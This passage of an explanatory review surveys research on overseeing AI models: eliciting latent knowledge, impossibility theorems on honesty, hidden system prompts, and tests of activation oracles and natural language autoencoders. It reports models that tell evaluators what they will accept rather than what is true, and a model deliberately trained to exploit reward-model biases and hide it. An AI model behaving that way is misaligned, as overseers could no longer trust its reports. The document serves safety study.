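The more direct remedy is to show the overseer the agent's thought process. In the one-way example, an overseer that found the input in the agent's memory could verify the string with a single computation. Arbital points out that the overseer would need to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. In an ordinary program, the input might sit in a variable with a descriptive name. In a neural network, it might be spread over thousands of activations. The random-string example is harder still, because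 the overseer would have to trace where the bits came from and be sure it had not missed another part of the computation.

### Saying what is so, or what the evaluator would accept

Suppose the overseer can see the thought process. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows about things its developers cannot check. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

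A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but tampers with the camera would also produce good footage. To predict that footage, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers could install more cameras, but then they would be competing with a system that searches for plans that would fool them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

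So they add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues work out why it might not. In their test case, the predictor and the human each reason with a network of linked variables, but the variables differ. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

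One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and reports the matching value in human terms. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answer to every training question, so training on those answers cannot separate them. When the predictor predicts a theft too subtle for a person to notice in the footage, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

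Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people labelled 1,000 cases and got five wrong, the direct translator would match 995 labels and the human simulator would match all 1,000, so training would favour the human simulator.

The reporter has access to everything the predictor computes, including the tampering, but it can fit the training data perfectly while ignoring most of that information. The activation readers that researchers have built since could fail in the same way. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that would work even in the worst case. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress or see clearly why the problem was hard.

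### The weather reporter and two theorems

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem and prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution. They describe the agent's situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the agent's decisions, and diamonds for the reward. An arrow from a variable into a square means the agent sees that variable when it decides.

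In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives a question about the weather and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. All of these have arrows into the square for its answer. Sunshine is another circle, with arrows to the measurements because it affects them, but no instrument records it. The developers see only the same report, so they can't reward a correct answer about sunshine, and no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward. Sunshine is *latent* for both the developers and the AI, but the AI may be better at inferring it from the measurements.

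The developers train the agent under some *distributions*, meaning versions of the world with particular statistics, and use it under others. For example, they might train it on reports from a country where the temperature averages 10°C, then use it on reports from one where it averages 20°C. An agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under all of these distributions. Suppose the reward depends on the real wind, and the agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from what is usual.

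Friedl and colleagues separate *truthfulness*, which is saying what is true, from *honesty*, which is saying what one believes. Let $P_A(y \mid o)$ be the probability that the agent, having observed $o$, gives to the answer $y$. That answer is honest if no other seems likelier to the agent:

$$P_A(y \mid o) = \max_{z} P_A(z \mid o)$$

If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, then "sunny" is the honest answer, even if the day turns out foggy. An honest mistake can come from a lack of information, as when a football referee relies on linesmen with a 99% record and they are wrong. It can also come from a bad model of the world, as when a referee overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

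An agent can always be honest, but it may not know enough to be truthful. Developers can check whether some answers are true, but they cannot directly observe what the agent believes. Rewarding correct answers still encourages honesty, because the agent does best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments where the agent's observations determine the answer, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones. Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that performs well enough under enough changes to its environment must have learned that environment's causal structure.

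So far, the reward has depended on whether the agent's answer $D$ matches the truth. In practice, an evaluator draws a conclusion $E$ and rewards the agent when $D$ matches $E$. Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make *learnable* mistakes during training, meaning that in some cases the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will conclude.

Suppose the evaluator judges sunshine mostly by warmth. On a warm, still morning, the agent puts the chance of sunshine at 0.3 but the chance that the evaluator will conclude "sunny" at 0.9. The answer "sunny" earns 0.9 on average, and the honest answer, "not sunny", earns 0.1. A robustly capable agent gives the answer that earns more, so it says "sunny". Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the evaluator's conclusion an *evaluation simulator*, a more general version of the human simulator.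 According to the theorem, when the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

Random slips do less damage. If the evaluator knows the truth but gets it backwards one time in ten, an agent that puts the chance of sunshine at 0.8 expects to hear "sunny" with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

and the honest answer still pays better.

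Theorem 5.2 assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but makes some under at least one distribution outside it. For example, the agent might train in a country where warm, dry days are always sunny, and then receive reports from another country where dust often hides the sun. The agent can infer the dust from the wind, but the evaluator can't.

| Case | Truth | Evaluator's conclusion | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
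|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, warm and dry | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Training, cold and wet | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| New country, warm and dusty | Not sunny | Sunny | Not sunny | Sunny |

The proof compares two reward functions, one that rewards giving the most likely true value and one that rewards matching the evaluator. Throughout training, the same answers score best under both, so an agent that pursues either one is robustly capable there. A training strategy is *indifferent* between the two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, which gives the wrong answer on the dusty day even though its abilities are intact. The proof states exactly the conditions for the kind of failure seen in the maze agent, which sought red things instead of doors.

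The theorem applies only if training is indifferent between the honest and dishonest agents. It would not apply if training favoured honest agents, perhaps because they are simpler. But developers would need grounds for believing this, and the agents' answers in training aren't evidence for it, since both agents give the same ones. The theorem shows that feedback that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. It doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, so such feedback might still usually work.

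Weather forecasters already have a way of making honesty pay, so it may seem strange that an AI weather reporter is a problem. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives sunshine a probability $p$ pays a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the sun shines and $p^2$ if it does not. A forecaster who really believes the probability is $q$ expects to pay

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p - q)$, so the expected penalty is lowest at $p = q$, and the forecaster does best to state the real belief. But scoring the forecast requires someone to check afterwards whether the sun shone, and nobody can check the value of a latent variable. Friedl and colleagues add that such schemes reward a forecaster for each forecast, whereas an AI model in use should answer honestly even when no reward follows.

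The theorem neither establishes nor rules out that methods using internal states can succeed where feedback on behaviour fails. An overseer that could see how the agent reached its answer might be able to tell whether it had reasoned about the sun or about the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution of their own, but they list feedback from interpretability methods among the approaches worth trying.

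An evaluation simulator may well encode whether it is sunny, and a probe could then read the truth from an agent whose answers are false. But developers need days labelled "sunny" and "not sunny" to fit the probe, and they have reliable labels only for days when the evaluator is right. On those days, a direction for "sunny" and a direction for "the evaluator would say sunny" fit equally well. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief have the same problem distinguishing "true" from "believed by most Westerners". Access to the activations is not enough by itself to separate the two directions, though developers might do so with other evidence, such as whether the probe's readings cohere.

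These results assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables. The agent may have wrong beliefs about sunshine, but it has a variable for sunshine, and the question refers unambiguously to that variable. The vault example drops this assumption, since the predictor there represents points in space where the human represents a diamond. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if a question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model of the world. The simplification makes their impossibility result more troubling, because developers can't guarantee honesty even when the translation problem is already solved. But their more encouraging result, that capable and well-informed agents are truthful when they are honest, may not hold for models that represent the world with different variables from ours.

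### Recovering a model's state from its text

The reporter in the vault has the predictor's internal states from the start. An outsider would have to work out such states from the model's outputs, and control engineers ask whether this is possible for machines of all kinds. They call a system *observable* if its outputs are enough to work out the state it started in. A car's position is not observable from its speedometer, since two cars that drive identically from different towns give the same readings. A system is *reconstructible* if its outputs are enough to work out its current state, even if the starting state remains unknown.

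Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, apply these ideas to language models. (The "feelings" of the title are, partly in jest, internal trajectories that outsiders cannot detect.) They take the model's state to be the last $c$ tokens of text, where $c$ is the most that it can take in at once. At each step, the oldest token drops out and a new one comes in:

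$$\mathbf{x}(t+1) = \big(x_2(t), \ldots, x_c(t), \pi(\phi(\mathbf{x}(t)))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the network and $\pi$ is the rule that picks a token from the network's output. Anyone who has read the last $c$ tokens a model produced knows its whole state. For example, if $c$ were 3 and the assistant had just written "account is open", counting each word as a token, its state would be those three words, whatever it had been before. The proof is little more than this observation. If the model has produced fewer than $c$ tokens, the observer also needs the opening text.

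Once the weights are fixed, a standard language model's activations are a function of the text, so an overseer with the weights and the full text can recompute all of them. The model therefore carries no information from one token to the next that the overseer can't read in the text or compute from it.

The result doesn't hold when some of the text is hidden. Most commercial assistants work from a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. Liu and colleagues tested this by placing one of 100 possible hidden tokens before ordinary user prompts and letting a model write up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely one. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, up to about 35% of the hidden tokens led to exactly the same text. The figure for LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, was about 20%. Hidden tokens that led to the same text still produced different internal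 states, and a reader couldn't have told from the output which state had occurred.

Liu and colleagues found that a well-chosen user prompt makes hidden text easier to identify. When they used optimisation to find a user prompt that would draw out differences between 1,000 hidden tokens in GPT-2, the largest group that still produced identical text shrank to about 1%. The exact figures mean little for today's much larger models, or for system prompts that run to thousands of words. But even at larger scale, there is no guarantee that the output identifies the hidden prompt, because different hidden prompts can still produce the same text.

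Whether someone counts as an outsider therefore depends on what they have access to. The bank wrote the assistant's instructions and supplied the account record, so if it also has the weights, it can recompute the assistant's internal states. The customer sees only the sentence "your account is open", which the assistant could have produced whether it misread the record, never received it, or lied.

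A model computes its activations from the text and its weights, so the activations contain no information that the text and weights lack. They can still save an overseer work, because the model has already done some of the computation. The text of a long program determines whether it contains a bug, but a person might need a week to find it, and an activation might already encode the answer. The overseer still has to find that activation and know how to read it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera feed and laser scans to a human operator. Both have the same data, but the operator cannot interpret the scans, while the drone may use them to judge the size and distance of objects ahead. An overseer with a complete record of a model's activations likewise starts out with data it cannot interpret.

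### Whether an overseer must be a model of its target

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to require even more of an overseer. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, claim that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They infer in the abstract that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate an animal's survival efficiently. Read this way, the theorem counts against the hope that a small, well-understood system could oversee a large one.

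Conant and Ashby prove something much weaker. The system is in some state $S$, the regulator makes a response $R$, and together these determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator counts as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy $H(Z)$. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that responds to the temperature outside.

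Suppose the outside temperature $S$ is 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees with equal probability, and heating adds $R$ degrees, so the room is at $S + R$. If the heating always adds 10, the room is equally often at 10, 15, 20 and 25, and the entropy of its temperature is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the thermostat sets $R = 20 - S$, the room is always at 20 and the entropy is zero. By the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way, so $R = h(S)$ for some function $h$. This need not hold for every best regulator, because a thermostat with two identical heaters could switch between them at random and do just as well.

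Here "model" means only the function $h$, which need not describe how weather works and can treat many states alike. If the room were deep underground, where the outside temperature made no difference, the best simple regulator would always supply the same heat, and that constant response would count as a model of the weather. The definition of success is also odd, because a thermostat that held the room at exactly 40 degrees would achieve zero entropy too.

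John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any maths paper. Wentworth says the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. Another reader, in *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, finds the main theorem correct but trivial. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model, which suggests that the original theorem does not extend easily beyond its narrow setting. They still think the intuition has some merit, and offer a new theorem for agents with bodies.

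The 1970 theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an overseer must be as complex as its target. An overseer that only passes or flags a reply needs a function from the target's states to two responses, and that function can ignore nearly everything about the target. But it must respond differently to states that call for different responses. In the bank's toy example, the activations $(2, 1)$ and $(0.4, 2.2)$ both score 2.0 along $v$, the direction for a frozen account. Along $u$, the direction that selects the reply, they score 1 and $-1$, so the assistant says "open" only in the first case. An overseer that reads only $v$ cannot flag the false reply without also flagging the true one.

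The set-up also leaves out most of what makes oversight hard. Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of the system directly, and the system does not change to evade it. The theorem puts no limit on how hard the function $h$ may be to compute. A checker for the one-way example needs only two responses, "yes" and "no", but it may have to work through $2^{125}$ inputs to choose between them.

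## Experiments in which one model reads another's activations

Activation readers will produce fluent English from almost any list of numbers, so most experimental work on them tests when that English is accurate.

### Secrets with a known answer

Researchers usually plant a trait in a model so that they know the correct answer in advance. In a popular test, they fine-tune a model (train it a little further) to play the party game Taboo, in which it gives hints for a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The model reading its activations is correct if it names the secret word.

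In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used 20 of these models, each with its own secret word, from a collection built by Cywiński and colleagues. Other models in the collection keep different kinds of secret. Some give answers that suit a user of one gender but deny knowing the user's gender. Another follows instructions written in base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits, without revealing the instructions.

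These secrets are a useful test only if simpler methods have trouble finding them. Researchers therefore compare a reader's score with baselines, such as getting the model to continue a sentence that begins "The secret is...". Secrets can also be too conspicuous, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations that are easy to read even on unrelated text. To reduce this problem, 90% of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo and gender models is ordinary chat.

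### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is an activation reader that answers questions. Its prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first two question marks stands for one activation from the target model. At an early layer, the software rescales that activation and adds it to the oracle's own activation for the placeholder. If $a$ is the target's activation and $p$ is the placeholder's, the result is

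$$p' = p + \lVert p \rVert \, \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert},$$

where the double bars stand for length. With $a = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $p = (0, 10)$, which has length 10, the oracle gets $(0, 10) + (6, 8) = (6, 18)$. An activation of $(30, 40)$ would give exactly the same result. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its size, and can take activations from different layers without recalibration.

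Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the activations came from conversations in which the target had special instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about how the target would behave. In others, the activations came from short texts, and the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about their content. In the remaining 60% or so, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. None of the examples involved a secret, or even a fine-tuned target.

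The oracles nevertheless found some secrets. On Taboo, they named the right word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that uses the model's internals was right 4% of the time. On the base64 instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps, while each oracle answered a single question. But on the base64 task, prompting the target to reveal its secret worked better than reading its activations.

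Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could detect that a model had learned to give harmful advice. They fine-tuned six models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and the original on the same harmless prompt. An AI investigator used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed, and scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the investigator identified the subject, such as risky finance, but not that anything was wrong with the model. There may have been little more to find, since half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and most of these models still behaved well on other subjects.

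The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The best was to list the possible words and have the oracle score each one, which also made all four oracles tested more accurate. This helps only an overseer who can already list what the model might be hiding.

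### Guessing from the text, or from memory

An oracle can answer correctly by recovering the text that produced the target's activations, without learning anything else about the target's internal state. Researchers call this *text inversion*. Activations encode much of the surrounding text, and most of an oracle's training rewards recovering it. For example, if a model is working on a modular arithmetic problem, an oracle could decode those words and reply that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, which anyone could have guessed from the transcript.

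*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model can guess the right answer without seeing any activations. It used factual questions from earlier tests of activation readers, such as which currency a country uses. A model trained to read the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% across six kinds of fact, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text. For a Mistral model, the copy with only the text did better, at 68% against 61%.

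Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn activations back into text, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the trained reader, and 76% of the athletes' sports, compared with 84%. The activations evidently held enough of the input to answer most of these questions without any information added by the target model.

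A second confound is what the reader model learned in its own training. If it decodes "United States" from an activation, it can output "dollar" without getting the currency from the target model. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people and then showed them only a name. This put the answers in the target's weights but not in the text or the reader's training. The readers did badly and often gave made-up answers based on their own training.

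Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt this test for their oracles. On three open models, an untrained reader answered about 5% of questions correctly and an oracle about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, an oracle reached 35%. The fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the models knew. Part of the shortfall may be due to the fine-tuned models, which scored near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions and may not have encoded the facts very firmly.

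*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes three tests in which text inversion cannot help, and the oracle scored at or near chance on all of them. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations recorded before the target started writing that answer. It produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem. In the second, the target had changed its answer to suit the user, then written reasoning that never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user's preference had not affected. The third used logic puzzles with a key fact missing, and the oracle could not identify what was confusing the target.

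The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the experimenters edited the earlier reasoning, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from near the point where the oracle was reading. Many other answers were too vague to be wrong. For example, "The model is thinking about a customer's account" would be true of the bank's assistant whether it was lying, mistaken or telling the truth. When the experimenters pressed for specifics, the oracles made up details.

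The oracles also succeeded at some tasks, mostly ones close to their training. They could detect that somebody was steering the target before its text visibly changed, and could often pick the right explanation from a list. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* concludes that the limitations look fixable and recommends that future tests include a run without activations, to show which correct answers don't depend on them.

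*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) addresses some of these complaints. Its oracles read several layers and tokens at once, train on text that the target wrote, and receive the activations at greater strength. They also train on a new set of conversational questions, which made the most difference. The new oracles score higher overall and confabulate less than the original, and their answers are much less vague.

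An oracle that does use the target's activations may still report a conclusion the target has not reached. Anthropic gives the example of a target whose activations contain several clues about a user but not the conclusion they suggest. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might combine the clues itself and report that the target thinks the user is Irish. A probe is less able to make this error because its calculation is so simple.

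### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need training questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train an activation-reading model without such questions. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If the result is close to the original, the description must have contained a lot of information about the activation, at least in a form that the reconstructor could use.

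For an activation $h$ and a description $z$ that the verbalizer (AV) writes, the reconstructor (AR) produces an estimate $AR(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

To make this number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. The result is the *fraction of variance explained*:

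$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the target produces only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, equally often. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and guessing this average every time gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs $(0.96, 0.28)$ for the first and $(0.28, 0.96)$ for the second, its squared error is $0.04^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.08$. The FVE is then $1 - 0.08/0.5 = 0.84$. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and descriptions that didn't help would score 0.

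Both models start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it has to reconstruct. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating guesses that another model made from the text alone.

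The main training then needs no summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor also trains on these descriptions, learning to predict the original activations from them. On Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the FVE ended up between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting known facts about the text or the target's behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 reader improved from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model with the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, and use them only to compare readers.

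The method takes a lot of compute. A reader that writes 500 tokens about each activation would write half a million tokens to cover one layer of a 1,000-token passage. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description could cover many tokens. This works better when the information is spread across many tokens. A Taboo model's secret shows up mainly at the start of its reply, so averaging dilutes it. When a model had invented a record because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage, and averaging across it made them easier to find.

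### How a false description can reconstruct an activation

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a letter about frozen peas" whenever an activation encoded a frozen account, and "a letter about fresh peas" whenever it encoded an open one. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it would learn to turn "frozen peas" into the activation for a frozen account, and the loss would be as low as if the descriptions were correct.

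Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and that a text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly. Chalnev's independent version of the method had already given some evidence for this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that descriptions from Chalnev's version picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back was working, and found that simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

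The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it do much to keep the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French. The FVE dropped only a little, so little of the information depended on the exact wording. This is evidence against hidden codes, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since false ones, such as those of peas, would also survive translation.

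*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Zhang and Turner. Reader models with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but some gave more plausible descriptions than others, so reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to which reader to believe.

Lek and colleagues show that the loss can also fail to reward a true description. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" is informative because it rules out two of the four possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the description doesn't lower the expected squared error of any guess, and the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

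### An AI investigator looks for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their readers on a task closer to an overseer's job. Researchers had deliberately misaligned the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, in an earlier project. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

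The investigator was another AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, read its activations or search its training data. To win, it had to discover that the target's odd habits all arose because the target knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned by grading 22 reports themselves.

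Without access to the training data, investigators that had a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed that the reply included chocolate, and read descriptions of the reply's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

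Raising the success rate from under 3% to 12% or more is clearly useful, but at least 85% of these investigations still ended without the answer. When investigators could search just the part of the training data that contained the false documents, they often found the study almost at once, and the reader added nothing. Readers mainly helped investigators connect a habit with its cause, and did little to help them find more of the target's individual habits.

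The objection about a reader's own knowledge applies to this result. The verbalizer's own training did not include the false documents, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held what the target had learned from them. It might have drawn the Oxford study from those weights rather than from an activation. But readers trained on a later layer named specific biases without mentioning reward models, which is hard to explain if the verbalizer was relying only on its weights. The source of the secret may not matter to an auditor who only needs to uncover it. Still, the Taboo result is better evidence that a reader can interpret activations, because those oracles were trained only on the original model and could not have learned the secret words in training.

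### Invented details

Models that read another model's activations often get the theme right and the details wrong. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description of its activations named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split such descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations. Claims that appeared at several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur.

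Trusting claims that recur is a useful rule, but it needs a control. In the arithmetic test, the oracle repeated the same few numbers whatever the target was computing, because it was biased towards them. A recurring claim is better evidence if it does not also appear when the reading model is given activations from unrelated text.

Another check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting true claims does more damage than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to settle any single case. The reconstructor also learned from the verbalizer's descriptions, so if the verbalizer used "frozen peas" as code for bank accounts, the reconstructor could still recover the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead judges each claim separately and compares the usual reconstructor's score with that of an independent one, which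 would have no reason to connect peas with bank accounts if it had never seen the code. It also fits new probes to the same activations.

Lek and colleagues measured how common confabulation is in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a sentence about a musician whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Yet the descriptions also contained enough correct information for a judge that saw nothing else to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

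These figures overstate the problem in one respect. If a reader correctly reported a suspicion that the other model had not voiced, the test would count the report as confabulation because the text does not support it, though this does not explain the three wrong surnames.

Findings differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues saw it rise with the FVE on three open models. Lek and colleagues therefore changed the reward. Their version, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help a second model remove it. A hint like "left or right" can then earn credit, because the noisy activation can help decide between the two. Compared with their own standard autoencoders, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72%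 on a Qwen model from Alibaba and from 78% to 61% on Google's Gemma. The descriptions remained about as useful for prediction.

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the reader trained without the judge wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with it correctly but vaguely described a "likely university setting". Using the judge only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

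The judge could check claims only against the text and the target's possible continuations of it. It was instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the target's inner state, since nobody could verify them. So the training corrected errors that an overseer could have caught by reading the transcript. It may or may not have improved the claims about inner state, which are the ones an overseer needs a reader for.

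### From planted traits to behaviour that arose by itself

Planted secrets may be easier to read than the causes of ordinary behaviour. A Taboo model represents its secret word even when nothing in the conversation suggests it, so a reader can succeed by looking for a concept that seems out of place. An overseer that has the original model can also subtract its activations from the Taboo model's and describe the difference. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used this method in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) to recover the secret word for most of the Taboo models they tested. Subtraction can't isolate a trait that developed gradually during a model's main training in the same way, because no earlier copy of the model is identical except for that trait.

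Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested readers on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out odd replies and look for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, while explaining some code, Gemma said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

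The researchers knew whether each edit substantially changed the behaviour. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and the proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to do so. Some versions of Opus could also consult an activation reader before answering.

| What Opus 4.8 could use | AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
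| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and neither did more queries or better prompts. The result was the same when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural language autoencoder, scoring 0.654 compared with 0.793 without it.

The descriptions changed Opus's predictions, sometimes for the better. In an earlier run, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. Every description of its explanation repeated this idea, and none mentioned the surrounding code. Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake if it saw the fragment alone. In another case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned, because it had copied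 the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Opus had taken this setting into account when it had only the transcript, but descriptions that mentioned famous streamers misled it.

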